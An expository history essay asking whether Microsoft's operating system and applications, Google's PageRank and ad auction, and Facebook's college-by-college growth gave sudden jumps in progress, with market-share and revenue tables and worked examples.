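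Investors were not worried by the settlement, and Microsoft's shares rose by $1.87 to $50.50 on the first day of trading after it. *Undocumented Corner*, a column in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, judged that the change had come "about four years too late". The applications barrier supports this view, because once nearly all new applications needed Windows, a manufacturer had little reason to install anything else, however it paid for its licences. The licences do not account for Microsoft's initial lead, which came from the IBM contract and the clones, but they may have stopped rivals from reducing it while MS-DOS was still easy to replace.

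### How Excel and Word overtook the leaders

Microsoft's success in applications came later. In 1991 Lotus, the maker of 1-2-3, had about 66% of spreadsheet revenue, and Microsoft's Excel had 19%. WordPerfect had 48% of word-processor revenue and Microsoft had 23%. By 1998 Microsoft dominated both markets.

Liebowitz and Margolis think Microsoft won because it had better products. They collected magazine reviews, counted how often each program came first, and compared the results with market shares. Excel won most of the spreadsheet comparisons they found over about ten years, and Lotus 1-2-3 won only one. Excel's market share rose by about eight percentage points a year.

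Liebowitz and Margolis found that Excel's rise and 1-2-3's fall were both fairly steady. If the market had tipped, Excel's share should have grown slowly at first and then faster once users expected it to win. They think users delayed because switching was costly and because Lotus might have caught up with its next version. Many businesses had also written macros, small programs that automate tasks inside a spreadsheet, and did not want to lose them. By their account, it took two disappointing generations of 1-2-3 to convince customers to switch.

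Lotus made its own situation worse. *Major Markets*, a chapter from Liebowitz and Margolis's book on the same research, describes how the company neglected the Macintosh, where it could have learned to write graphical software. It spent years on several versions of its spreadsheet for DOS and wrote one for OS/2. It released Improv, its most original product, for the NeXT, an expensive computer that few people bought. Microsoft had been selling Excel for the Macintosh since 1985 and brought it to Windows in 1987, before most PCs could run it well.

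Two comparisons bear on whether Microsoft needed control of the operating system. Between 1988 and 1990, Word and Excel had market shares 40 to 60 percentage points higher on the Macintosh than on the PC, although Apple owned the Macintosh's operating system. On Windows, which Microsoft did control, Microsoft Money could not displace Intuit's Quicken, the leader in personal finance software. Quicken had better reviews and kept 70–80% of the Windows market in the early 1990s, even though Microsoft charged less.

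Critics reply that bundling and control of Windows also mattered. Suppose Microsoft sells Word and Excel for $200 each, or both in a suite for $250. Someone who already wants Excel can add Word for $50, so WordPerfect has to compete with a price of $50. Gandal and colleagues estimated how buyers valued each product and simulated a market in which Lotus sold only a spreadsheet, WordPerfect sold only a word processor, and Microsoft sold both. When Microsoft introduced a suite in this simulation, it took market share from the other two. Customers also gained, partly because the programs in a suite worked well together.

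The simulation does not show exactly how much of Microsoft's success came from its suite, because it uses 62 data points and many of the estimates are not statistically significant. Lotus and WordPerfect also sold suites and could still win customers. The market research firm Dataquest (1996) reported that Microsoft's share of suite shipments fell from 82.3% to 76.5% in a single quarter, while Lotus's rose from 15.4% to 20.1%.

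The change from DOS to Windows probably mattered more. WordStar led word processing on CP/M, WordPerfect on DOS and Word on Windows (smoliva, *Computer Chronicles Revisited 85*). In 1991 Microsoft already took about two-thirds of the revenue from spreadsheets for Windows, but Windows was still a small part of the market. If every firm had kept its share of Windows sales while DOS disappeared, Microsoft's share of all spreadsheet revenue would have risen from 19% to about two-thirds. By the same calculation, its share of word processor revenue would have risen from 23% to only about 37%, so Word must also have won customers from other Windows programs.

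Microsoft had some control over this change. It released Office 95 on the same day as Windows 95, and its competitors were slow to release versions for the new system. Programmers had long complained that Microsoft's applications used Windows features that the company had not documented for outsiders. As Tech Monitor reported, the 1994 settlement did not address this complaint. Novell, which owned WordPerfect from 1994 to 1996, later sued Microsoft for withholding technical information about Windows 95, but lost on appeal in 2013.

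The reviews do not settle the dispute, because the early products were also the good ones. Excel was both the first Windows spreadsheet and the best. Quicken is more informative, because Intuit had a good Windows version as early as Microsoft did and kept its lead. Owning Windows seems to have helped Microsoft most against competitors that were late or had a weaker product.

### The browser contest

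Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994, and it soon became the usual way to view the Web. It threatened Microsoft because developers could write applications that relied on the browser instead of on Windows. These applications could run on any computer that had Navigator, including a Macintosh. If enough developers wrote them, users would no longer need Windows to get the applications they wanted, and the applications barrier would fall. Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, posed a similar threat. The danger to Microsoft was still in the future, since Judge Jackson found in 1999 that neither Navigator nor Java could yet support full-featured office programs.

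Microsoft released Internet Explorer in July 1995, gave it away and included it with Windows. It barred PC manufacturers from removing Explorer's icon. In 1996 AOL, the largest online service, agreed to use Explorer as its main browser in return for a place on the Windows desktop.

By Microsoft's estimates, Navigator's share of browser use fell from more than 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Explorer's rose from about 5% to 36%. The two were nearly level by mid-1998, and by 2002 most counts gave Explorer more than 90%. The early figures are rough because some internet access providers stored copies of popular pages, which hid visits from the counters, and AOL put its own name on other companies' browsers.

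Liebowitz and Margolis again attribute Explorer's success to its quality. Reviewers preferred Navigator until the second half of 1996, and Explorer gained little market share until then, even though it was free. It then gained about 40 percentage points in two years as its reviews improved. This is good evidence that giving Explorer away was not enough. It is weaker evidence that the contracts made no difference, because Microsoft signed the AOL deal only a few months before its browser caught up, so better distribution would have produced a rise at about the same time as a better browser.

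*U.S. v. Microsoft*, a Department of Justice filing from the trial, argued that Microsoft's main gain was the protection of Windows. The strategy could succeed even if Microsoft earned nothing from Explorer, as long as it stopped Navigator from becoming so common that developers could rely on it instead of Windows.

### The case against Microsoft

The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Jackson published his findings of fact in November 1999 and ruled the next spring that Microsoft had broken competition law. On June 7, 2000, as The Sedona Conference records, he ordered the company to split in two. One company would have owned Windows and the other the applications, including Internet Explorer.

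Microsoft appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which in June 2001 unanimously upheld the central finding that Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs and had used illegal means to keep it. Those means included restrictions on what PC manufacturers could change in Windows, exclusive deals with Internet access providers and threats to Intel over Java. Microsoft had also misled Java developers about its programming tools, which produced applications that ran only on Windows.

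But the court reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market, because the government had not properly defined that market or shown what would keep new rivals out of it. It sent back the claim that Microsoft had illegally tied Explorer to Windows and asked the lower court to weigh the harm against any benefits, but the government dropped the claim. The judges also cancelled the break-up and removed Judge Jackson from the case. He had held no hearing on the remedy, and he had talked privately to reporters about the case while it was still going on.

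The appeals court also noted that Judge Jackson had not found that Navigator and Java would have ended the Windows monopoly if Microsoft had behaved lawfully. The court could hold Microsoft liable because its conduct was reasonably capable of preserving the monopoly, but it wanted clearer proof that the conduct had actually done so before breaking up the company.

In November 2001 the government and Microsoft agreed on a milder remedy, which the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* describes. A new judge approved most of it a year later. Microsoft could not punish manufacturers that promoted rival software, and it had to let manufacturers and their customers hide Explorer and make another browser the default. It also had to publish the Windows interfaces that its own browser and similar products used. The restrictions expired in 2011, after two extensions. Explorer already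 had most of the market when they began, so they came too late to help Netscape.

### Was any step a jump?

Sales of Windows nearly tripled between 1992 and 1994, growing about 70% a year. They grew 69% in 1995, so the release of Windows 95 did not lift them above the trend. Excel's market share also rose without a jump, gaining a steady eight percentage points a year. Explorer gained share much faster, but Liebowitz and Margolis found shifts of 50 or 60 points within two years in both personal finance software and cheap desktop publishing software. These figures don't measure how quickly the products improved, although reviewers considered some versions large advances.

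The IBM contract was the closest Microsoft came to a sudden advantage. Within about a year, Microsoft went from having no operating system of its own to supplying the main one for the most important new computer on the market. This change can't be measured in years of progress, because the market for IBM's personal computer had not existed before. There was also no comparable leap in technology, and Microsoft got most of the benefit only as other manufacturers built clones of IBM's machine.

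## What did PageRank add, and how did Google come to lead search?

People usually credit Google's lead in search to PageRank, a formula that scores web pages by the links between them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed it as doctoral students at Stanford University, built a search engine around it, and founded Google in September 1998. Ten years later Google handled well over half of all web searches in the United States.

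### Search before Google

A search engine copies pages from the Web and builds an index, which lists the pages where each word appears. When someone types a query, the engine finds the pages that contain those words and puts them in order. Both the indexes and the number of queries grew quickly in the 1990s. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper in which Brin and Page introduced Google, reports that the World Wide Web Worm indexed 110,000 pages in 1994 and answered about 1,500 queries a day. By November 1997, the largest engines claimed to index up to 100 million pages, and AltaVista claimed to handle 20 million queries a day.

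Ranking the pages was harder. Franceschet (2010) explains in *PageRank* that early engines used only a content score, which measures how closely a page matches the query. An engine might count how often the query words appear and give extra weight to words in the title. This works in a small, well-kept library, but on the Web thousands of pages may match equally well, and most people look only at the first few.

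Some content scores also favoured very short pages, because a page with few words besides the query matches it closely. Brin and Page saw a major engine return a page containing only a three-word insult and a picture for the query "Bill Clinton". In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines listed its own search page in the top ten results for its name.

Content scores were also easy to cheat. The author of a page controls every word on it, so a travel agent could repeat "cheap flights" hundreds of times in white letters on a white background. Readers would not notice the words, but the page would rise in the results. Brin and Page wrote that many companies already made a business of manipulating search engines. Yahoo avoided the problem by having people choose and sort websites, but such a directory was expensive, slow to update and too small to cover unusual subjects.

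### How PageRank works

PageRank scores a page using the links it receives from other pages, which the page's author does not fully control. It treats each link as a recommendation. A link counts for more if the page it comes from has a high score, and for less if that page links to many others.

Written so that all scores add up to 1, the equation for the score of page A is:

PR(A) = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × [PR(T₁) ÷ C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ) ÷ C(Tₙ)]

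N is the number of pages on the Web, and T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A. C(T) is the number of links on page T, so a page with a score of 0.10 and five links passes 0.02 along each. The damping factor, d, is usually 0.85, so links distribute 85% of the total score and every page gets an equal share of the remaining 15%. Brin and Page printed the equation without dividing by N, so their scores add up to the number of pages, although their text gives the total as one.

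The equation also describes a "random surfer", an imaginary person who starts on a random page and keeps clicking on links without looking at what they are about. At each step, the surfer has an 85% chance of following one of the links on the page and a 15% chance of getting bored and jumping to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. Without the jumps, the surfer could get stuck in a group of pages that link only to each other. On a page with no links, the surfer always jumps.

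Because every score depends on other scores, a computer has to work them out in rounds. For example, a web might have four pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C. Each page starts with 25 of the 100 points and receives at least 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 points in every round.

In the first round, C receives half of A's points (12.5), all of B's (25) and all of D's (25), for a total of 62.5. Its new score is 3.75 + 0.85 × 62.5 = 56.9. B receives only the other half of A's points, so its score falls to 3.75 + 0.85 × 12.5 = 14.4. A receives all of C's 25 points and stays at 25. No page links to D, so its score drops to the minimum of 3.75. The next round repeats the calculation with the new scores.

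| Page | Links to it | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 52.1 | 29.1 | 38.9 | 37.3 |
| B | 1 | 25.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 25.9 | 16.1 | 19.6 |
| C | 3 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 29.8 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 39.4 |
| D | 0 | 25.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The scores swing back and forth at first because C passes its whole score to A, but the swings shrink. A and B have one incoming link each, so a simple count would rank them equally. PageRank gives A almost twice B's score because A's link comes from C, the most important page, which links only to A.

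The method works on a much larger scale because the number of rounds stays small. Franceschet estimates that three digits of accuracy take 43 rounds when d is 0.85. Brin and Page could score 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation. The scores don't depend on the query, so Google could calculate them in advance and combine them with a content score when someone searched.

PageRank made cheating harder but not impossible. If a search engine indexes a thousand new pages that no other page links to, and each links only to the same obscure page, that page's score rises to about 851 times the minimum. Spammers soon built such "link farms", and Google had to find ways to discount them.

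### Older versions of the idea

Franceschet traces the circular reasoning behind PageRank to 1949, when the sociologist John Seeley studied popularity among children. Seeley thought a child's popularity depended on both how many children chose that child as a friend and how popular those children were. He wrote this as a set of equations and solved them. Leo Katz published a related measure of social status in 1953, in which endorsements weaken as they pass along a chain. In 1965 Charles Hubbell added a minimum status that each person has regardless of endorsements, which corresponds to the first term in the PageRank equation.

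Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin came closest to PageRank in 1976. They ranked scientific journals by the citations each received, weighted by the influence of the citing journal and adjusted for how many references each journal made. If journals become web pages and citations become links, their equation is PageRank without the damping factor. *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank* (2013) calls PageRank a further development of citation analysis and says that Page and Brin did not fully reveal where their ideas came from. Page and Brin did write that they were extending citation counting, but they did not mention Pinski and Narin.

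Other people were using links in web search at about the same time. Robin Li, an engineer at a financial information company, built a search engine called RankDex in 1996. It ranked pages by the links pointing to them and the words in those links. Li applied for a patent in early 1997 and later co-founded Baidu, which became China's leading search engine. In 1997, Massimo Marchiori, an Italian computer scientist whom Brin and Page cite, published a method that scored a page partly by the information a reader could reach from it, with less credit for pages more clicks away.

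Jon Kleinberg's HITS, which appeared in 1998, gives each page two scores. A page is a good "authority" if good "hubs" link to it, and a good hub if it links to good authorities. A university's home page might be an authority, while a list of universities might be a hub. Franceschet concludes that Kleinberg and the Google founders worked independently. He also points out that HITS is easier to cheat than PageRank, since anyone can raise a page's hub score by adding links from it to famous sites.

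The mathematics behind PageRank was more than twenty years old, and at least three other people thought of ranking web pages by their links within about two years of Page and Brin. The two students added a version that was hard to manipulate and could score tens of millions of pages before any query arrived, and they built a working search engine that used it.

### How much better were the results?

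Brin and Page wrote that in their own experience Google gave better results than the major commercial engines for most searches. As evidence they printed Google's results for "Bill Clinton", which began with the White House, and invited readers to try the engine. They did not measure the improvement, and acknowledged that a true test would need an extensive user study. The prototype was worse than its rivals in some ways. It covered 24 million pages when the largest engines claimed 100 million, and most queries took between one and ten seconds.

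Independent tests suggest that commercial search engines had plenty of room for improvement. In *Results and Challenges in Web Search Evaluation*, Hawking, Craswell and colleagues (1999) compared five well-known engines with six research systems from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of search experiments. They judged the commercial engines' ranking to be "by no means state-of-the-art". A newcomer could therefore do much better than AltaVista without being far ahead of the best laboratory systems.

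The most useful early comparison was made in October 2000. For *Which Search Engine is best at finding Online Services?*, Hawking, Craswell and Griffiths (2001) sent the same queries to 11 search engines and pooled the results so that the assessor did not know which engine had found which page. Of these queries, 54 asked for information, such as how a digital camera works, and 106 asked for a service, such as ordering flowers. The researchers then counted how many of each engine's first ten results were good.

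Google came first on both sets of queries. Its lead over most engines was statistically significant, so chance was unlikely to explain it. But it was not significantly ahead of Fast or Northern Light on the information queries, or of Northern Light on the services queries. With so few queries, the test could have missed a modest difference, but the results still count against the idea that Google was far better than every other engine two years after it opened. AltaVista, the best-known engine of 1997, came ninth out of 11 on both sets.

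Other experiments tried to isolate the value of links and found surprisingly little evidence that they helped. *The importance of anchor text for ad hoc search revisited* (2010) notes that many years of TREC research failed to show that links improved ordinary searches for information on a topic. In *Query-independent evidence in home page finding* (2003), Upstill, Craswell and Hawking noted that commercial engines widely used link scores, although little published work supported the practice.

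PageRank did not do especially well even among link scores. *HITS on the Web* (Najork, Zaragoza and Taylor, 2007) compared several ranking methods using 463 million pages and 28,043 real queries. HITS beat PageRank but was only about as good as counting the links to each page. A good text formula beat all the link scores "by a large margin", according to a passage quoted in the blog post *HITS, PageRank, and keeping it simple* (2007). The researchers worked for Microsoft and Yahoo, Google's main rivals, though they had expected HITS to do better than it did. A larger problem is that by 2007 spammers had spent years creating links to deceive Google, so PageRank may have been more useful in 1998.

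Links helped far more when a person was looking for a particular website. Anchor text, the words people click on in a link, often names the site the link leads to. Craswell, Hawking and Robertson (2001) set up 300 searches for the main page of a given site and applied the same text formula first to the words on each page, then to the anchor text of links pointing to it. Anchor text was twice as effective. This is the clearest figure for how much links helped, but it measures the benefit of anchor text, not PageRank.

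### The rest of the search engine

Google used anchor text, the words of a link, from the start. Most engines credited these words only to the page that contained the link. Google also credited them to the page the link led to, so it could find the White House's page even though its copy of the Web did not include that page. Brin and Page took this idea from the World Wide Web Worm, but they applied it on a large scale, with 259 million pieces of anchor text, and used it mainly to improve the order of the results.

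The prototype also recorded where each word appeared on a page, its font size and whether it was in the title. In a search for "Bill Clinton", a page with the two words next to each other scored higher than one with them in different paragraphs. Repeating a word raised a page's score only up to a point, which made the oldest spamming trick less effective. Brin and Page designed the ranking so that no single factor, including PageRank, had too much influence.

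To answer queries quickly, Google divided its index among many cheap computers. If one machine needs ten seconds to search the whole index, a hundred machines with a hundredth of it each can finish in about a tenth of a second, plus the time to combine their answers. Cheap machines break down often, so Google kept copies of each part and wrote software that switched to another copy when one failed. By 2003 Google had more than 15,000 ordinary PCs. Inktomi, a rival that supplied search results to Yahoo, had built its engine from groups of inexpensive computers before Google existed.

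Google's index grew in large steps. In June 2000 Google announced that it covered a billion pages, although it knew of almost half of them only from links on other pages. It doubled its index again in 2004, to 8 billion pages, according to its *2004 Founders' Letter*. Neither step was unusual by earlier standards. The largest search index had grown about 900-fold between 1994 and November 1997, but took until mid-2000 to grow another tenfold. A sudden doubling in 2004 would have put Google no more than a year or two ahead of the slower trend since 2000.

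Testing added the most over time. Even the 1998 prototype let trusted users rate results. It saved their ratings, so the founders could see how a change to the ranking formula affected all the searches rated so far. Google later employed outside raters and showed experimental versions to small groups of users. By its own count, it made more than 450 improvements to search in 2007, about nine a week. As an illustration, if each made the results just 0.1% more useful, together they would make them 57% more useful in a year. A company could therefore move ahead without making any single change that users would notice.

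Some of these changes repaired weaknesses in Google's methods. Groups of people could use anchor text to play pranks known as Google bombs, in which they all linked to a page with the same insulting phrase so that the page came up in searches for that phrase. According to lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, Google fixed many of these in 2007 by changing how it weighted links. By then PageRank was one of a great many signals Google used to rank pages.

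### The advertising auction

Good search results did not bring in money by themselves. In 1999 Page and Brin offered to sell their technology to Excite, a leading web portal, for about $1 million, and Excite refused even after they lowered the price. Portals earned money by keeping visitors on their pages, and a better search engine sent people away faster. Excite's refusal suggests that an experienced rival did not see PageRank as an overwhelming advantage, though Excite may have made a mistake.

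Google's business model came mostly from GoTo, which the entrepreneur Bill Gross launched in 1998. GoTo let advertisers bid for places in its search results. The highest bidder appeared first, and advertisers paid only when someone clicked. GoTo changed its name to Overture in 2001 and sold advertisements for other companies' search pages. Google opened its AdWords system in 2000 but at first charged advertisers each time an ad was shown. In February 2002 it introduced its own auction for clicks, with two important changes.

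Google multiplied each bid by the share of viewers it expected to click, and ranked the advertisements by the result. It also charged the winner only the minimum needed to stay ahead of the next advertiser. Under GoTo's original rules, advertisers paid their full bids, so they kept lowering their bids to just above the next highest and raising them again whenever a rival outbid them.

Suppose a hotel and an airline are bidding for one advertising space. The hotel will pay up to $1.00 a click, and 2% of viewers would click on its advertisement. The airline will pay up to $0.60 a click, and 4% would click on its advertisement.

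- Under GoTo's rule, the hotel wins and pays its own bid. It soon discovers that $0.61 is enough. A thousand showings bring 20 clicks and earn $12.20.
- Under Google's rule, the hotel scores 1.00 × 2% = 0.020 and the airline scores 0.60 × 4% = 0.024, so the airline wins. To match the hotel's score it has to pay 0.020 ÷ 4% = $0.50 a click. A thousand showings bring 40 clicks and earn $20.

Google earns more in this example even though the winner pays less for each click. Viewers also see an advertisement that interests twice as many of them. The airline would pay $0.50 whether it bid $0.60 or $0.80, so it has no reason to keep adjusting its bid. (With several spaces on a page, advertisers can sometimes gain by bidding less than a click is worth to them, but the prices are still much steadier.)

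Google's founders complained in their 1998 paper that search technology was too oriented towards advertising. In 2002 Overture sued Google for infringing its patent on an advertising method. Yahoo bought Overture the following year, and in August 2004 Google gave Yahoo 2.7 million shares to settle this and another dispute and to gain the right to use the method. Google sold shares to the public later that month at $85 each, as Google (2004) announced, so the settlement was worth about $230 million.

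### From 10,000 searches a day to two-thirds of the market

Google reported answering about 10,000 queries a day in late 1998, 3 million a day by September 1999 and around 100 million a day by the end of 2000. Most of its early users came without any advertising, which is good evidence that they found it noticeably better than the search engines they had been using. Google overtook the leaders very quickly, but it did not lift search traffic above its earlier trend. The busiest engine's traffic had doubled about every three months between 1994 and 1997, while Google's 100 million queries a day were only five times what AltaVista had claimed three years earlier.

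Two contracts brought Google's results to people who had never visited its site. In June 2000 Yahoo, then one of the most popular sites on the Web, chose Google to replace Inktomi in supplying results that Yahoo's own directory could not. In May 2002 AOL dropped Overture and chose Google for both results and advertisements. Google guaranteed AOL a minimum payment, which was risky for a company that had taken in only $86 million the year before.

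Google first made its accounts public in its *Form S-1* (2004), the draft prospectus of April 29, 2004 for its share sale. The filing showed that Google had been profitable since 2001 and had earned $105.6 million in 2003 on revenue of $961.9 million, as eWeek (2004) reported. That revenue figure excluded much of the money that Google collected from advertisers and passed on to partner websites. Later reports included it, and the quarterly accounts that Google (2004) published in autumn 2004 gave revenue of $953.8 million for the first nine months of 2003 alone.

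The table uses the newer basis from 2002. The shares come from comScore, a company that measures internet use, and are for December except in 2005. No consistent series goes back to Google's first years.

| Year | Revenue ($ millions) | Growth | Share of US searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 2000 | 19 | – | – |
| 2001 | 86 | 352% | – |
| 2002 | 440 | 409% | – |
| 2003 | 1,466 | 234% | – |
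| 2004 | 3,189 | 118% | – |
| 2005 | 6,139 | 92% | 37% (July) |
| 2006 | 10,605 | 73% | 47% |
| 2007 | 16,594 | 56% | 58% |
| 2008 | 21,796 | 31% | 64% |
| 2009 | 23,651 | 9% | 66% |

ComScore changed its method in 2007, which probably explains part of that year's rise. From July 2005 to December 2008, Google's share rose by about eight percentage points a year, the same pace as Excel's in the 1990s. It then levelled off. *New perspectives on Web search engine research* (2012) cites 65% for 2011. In much of Europe, Google's share was already above 90%.

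Early market shares are also hard to interpret because they depend on what counts as a Google search. Someone who searched on Yahoo in 2003 used Yahoo's page but saw Google's results. Yahoo replaced Google with its own engine in February 2004, after buying Inktomi and Overture, which owned AltaVista and Fast's search engine. Google suddenly lost a large source of queries, but its revenue more than doubled that year.

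### One large step or many small ones?

One reason to think search improved in a large step is that links were a new kind of evidence. Text formulas had improved for decades, but they could not measure a page's reputation when its own text was misleading. In 1998 two students with a much smaller index than AltaVista's could return the White House site first in a search where most major engines did not list it at all. Craswell, Hawking and Robertson showed that one use of links could double an engine's success at an important task. If usefulness had been improving by a few percent a year, a doubling would have equaled many years of progress.

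There is no series of comparable test results for search engines from 1994 to 1998, though, so the earlier rate of progress is unknown and AI Impacts' method cannot convert the jump into years of progress at that rate. The doubling also compares anchor text alone with page text alone, while an actual engine could use both. Researchers found the weakest evidence for PageRank, the part of Google that was most clearly its own. *How to make the top ten* (Fortunato, Boguna and colleagues, 2005) even proposed a way to approximate PageRank from the number of links to a page.

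More of the evidence supports gradual improvement than a sudden advance. RankDex and HITS suggest that link-based search would have arrived at nearly the same time without Google. By October 2000, a careful test could not separate Google from at least one rival, although quick imitation can hide how large the original advance was. Google's later gains in speed, coverage and ranking came from continual work, much of it on ideas that others had tried first. PageRank was probably a real but moderate advance that improved a very good combination of methods.

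Quality also explains Google's early growth better than its later dominance. In *The retrieval effectiveness of web search engines*, Lewandowski (2008) asked people to judge the results of their own queries from five engines whose names were hidden. He found no significant difference between Google's results and Yahoo's, although Google's short descriptions of the results were better. In those years, Google's share of US searches was growing rapidly while Yahoo's was shrinking. Better descriptions, habit, and contracts that made Google the default may have helped.

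Google kept a longer lead in advertising. Yahoo owned the company that had pioneered the search auction, but it ranked ads by bid alone until February 2007, five years after Google began to factor in expected clicks. During those years Google could earn more than Yahoo from the same number of searches, so it could offer partners like AOL more money for their searches.

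## How did Facebook overtake the social networks before it?

Facebook opened seven years after the first social network, yet it overtook rivals that already had millions of users. This is surprising because network effects should protect whichever social network comes first. A new one is of little use to a person whose friends are all on the old one, whereas someone who preferred Google to AltaVista could switch alone and lose nothing.

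### SixDegrees, Friendster and MySpace

*Social Network Sites* (boyd and Ellison, 2008) defines a social network site as a service where people make a profile, list the users they are connected to, and browse other users' lists. By this definition the first was SixDegrees, which opened in 1997. It attracted millions of users but closed in 2000. Most people didn't yet have many friends online, so they found little to do after accepting a few friend requests, and few wanted to meet strangers. The founder later thought he had simply been too early.

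Friendster opened in 2002 as a competitor to dating sites. Its founder, Jonathan Abrams, assumed that friends of friends would make better partners than strangers. The site had 300,000 users before the press began writing about it in May 2003. Google offered $30 million for it that year, but Abrams refused (*A cautionary tale from Silicon Valley*, Taipei Times, 2006).

Friendster's computers could not cope with its growth. A student paper from autumn 2003, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, reports that pages took between 30 seconds and a minute to load. According to Mental Floss' *Antisocial Media*, the investors considered the delays mundane and preferred to discuss partnerships. Viget's *Friendster Lesson* quotes Kent Lindstrom, an early employee, who remembered the board talking about "the next thing" when "our site didn't work".

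Friendster also quarrelled with its most active users. They could only see profiles within four steps of their own, so they added strangers as friends to see more. Some created fake profiles of celebrities or universities, known as "Fakesters", through which thousands of others could connect. The company deleted these, along with the profiles of some real people whose photos looked unrealistic. Users also found that their bosses and old classmates were reading the same profile as their close friends. Many early users left, and Friendster declined in the United States, although it became very popular in Southeast Asia.

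MySpace's founders started it in 2003 partly to attract unhappy Friendster users. When a rumour spread that Friendster would begin charging, its users sent each other messages recommending MySpace and other sites. MySpace also welcomed some rock bands that Friendster had expelled for breaking its rules on profiles, and their fans followed. MySpace had failed to stop users from putting HTML, the code that controls how a web page looks, into their profiles. When people used it to redesign their pages, MySpace let them continue.

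Teenagers joined MySpace in large numbers from 2004, and Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought the site in July 2005 for $580 million. At its peak a year later, it was the most visited website in the United States, with 4.5% of all traffic, according to Fortune's *MySpace a place for what again* (2010).

### One college at a time

Mark Zuckerberg opened Facebook (then called Thefacebook) in February 2004 to people with a Harvard email address. According to the World Economic Forum's *How Facebook grew from 0 to 2.3 billion users in 15 years* (2019), it promised to let them find people at their school, see who was in their classes and look up their friends' friends. Facebook began adding other colleges in March and had a million users by the end of the year.

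A social network with only 6,000 members can be useful if they know each other. Suppose a student has 100 friends, all at a college of 10,000 people. If 6,000 people at the college join a network, the student will find about 60 friends there. If the 6,000 members are instead drawn at random from a country with 100 million Internet users, the student can expect to find 0.006 friends.

The network effect depends much more on how many of a person's contacts have joined than on the total number of users. MySpace's millions of users elsewhere gave it little advantage at a college where most students used Facebook. A newcomer that couldn't attract tens of millions of people at once could still grow by attracting a few thousand at a time.

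The email rule also confirmed that people belonged to the college they named. By default, only members of the same network could see each other's profiles, so students did not have to worry about their bosses seeing them, as Friendster's users did. boyd and Ellison think the rule helped make the site feel private and intimate. It probably also made growth easier to plan for, because the size of each new college was known in advance.

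In September 2005, 60% of Facebook's 3.85 million members logged in every day, according to ITPro's *Facebook turns 10*. Facebook opened to high schools that month, to employees of certain companies in May 2006, and on September 26, 2006 to anyone aged 13 or over with an email address. By then it had large groups of users who could bring in family and friends from outside.

Facebook's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first mover wins. The general public could not join Facebook until MySpace was at its peak in the United States, yet Facebook still won that market. The idea could be defended for colleges if each is treated as a separate market, since Facebook may have been early in many of them.

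### Did any new feature speed up growth?

Facebook added photos in October 2005 and photo tagging in December, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook Turns 10*. Tagging a friend attached the friend's name to a picture and linked the picture to the friend's profile. One person with a camera could therefore add pictures to a dozen other people's profiles and give each of them a reason to visit the site.

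Facebook launched News Feed on September 6, 2006. Until then, users had to visit each friend's profile to see what had changed. News Feed gathered the changes on one page. Many users protested that it exposed their activities, although the same people could already see all this information. Three weeks later, Facebook opened registration to the public.

In May 2007 Facebook launched a platform that let outside developers write applications to run inside the site, such as one that compared friends' taste in films. This gave Facebook a second network effect, between users and developers, like the one that protected Windows. In February 2009 Facebook added the Like button, which lets people respond to a post with one click.

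The table shows how many people used Facebook at least once a month. The figures up to 2006 are company data published by the Associated Press (2012). Those for 2010 and 2011 come from Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), the prospectus for its share sale, and the rest are from the World Economic Forum's *Facebook is about to hit 2 billion users* (2017).

| End of year | Monthly users (millions) | Growth | Changes during the year |
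|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 | – | Opening at Harvard and other colleges |
| 2005 | 5.5 | 450% | High schools, photos, tagging |
| 2006 | 12 | 118% | News Feed, open registration |
| 2007 | 58 | 383% | Developer platform |
| 2008 | 150 | 159% | Spanish version, iPhone application |
| 2009 | 360 | 140% | Like button |
| 2010 | 608 | 69% | – |
| 2011 | 845 | 39% | – |

Facebook's user growth stands out only in 2007, when it sped up after slowing the year before. The number of users grew about 15% a month in 2005 and 7% a month in 2006. It then rose from 12 million at the end of 2006 to 20 million in April 2007, or about 14% a month, and to 50 million by October, or about 16% a month. The growth rate had therefore doubled before the developer platform existed, and it rose only slightly afterwards. Open registration is the most likely cause of the doubling, although News Feed arrived so close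 to it that their effects can't be separated using these figures.

The other features had no visible effect on user growth. Growth slowed in the year after tagging began, perhaps because Facebook was running out of students to recruit. Users grew by about 8% a month in the last five months of 2008 and 7% a month in the five months after the Like button appeared. These features may have mattered more for keeping people on the site, which monthly user counts mostly don't measure.

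Even 2007 was only a small jump. That year's growth would have taken about 15 months at the average rate of the previous two years, so Facebook got three months ahead of its trend. If the slower pace of 2006 is the baseline, it got about a year ahead. Two years of data are too few for a reliable trend, but both results are far short of a ten-year discontinuity.

### Passing MySpace

The table combines worldwide audience figures from the research firm Comscore with American ones from Comscore and its competitor Nielsen. Because these independent firms measured both sites, their figures are easier to compare than the companies' own counts. They count visitors, including people without an account, so their totals for Facebook are higher than its number of active users.

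| Date | Area | MySpace (millions) | Facebook (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | World | 66.4 | 14.1 |
| June 2007 | World | 114.1 | 52.2 |
| June 2008 | World | 117.6 | 132.1 |
| April 2009 | World | 126.9 | 307.1 |
| October 2006 | US (Nielsen) | 49.5 | 8.7 |
| October 2007 | US (Nielsen) | 58.8 | 19.5 |
| May 2008 | US | 73.7 | 35.6 |
| May 2009 | US | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| June 2009 | US | 68.4 | 77.0 |

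Facebook took the worldwide lead in April 2008, according to Comscore's *Social Networking Explodes Worldwide as Sites Increase their Focus on Cultural Relevance* (2008). More than four-fifths of its growth in the year to June 2008 came from outside North America. Its audience quadrupled in Europe and grew more than elevenfold in Latin America. Comscore attributed much of this growth to translated versions of the site.

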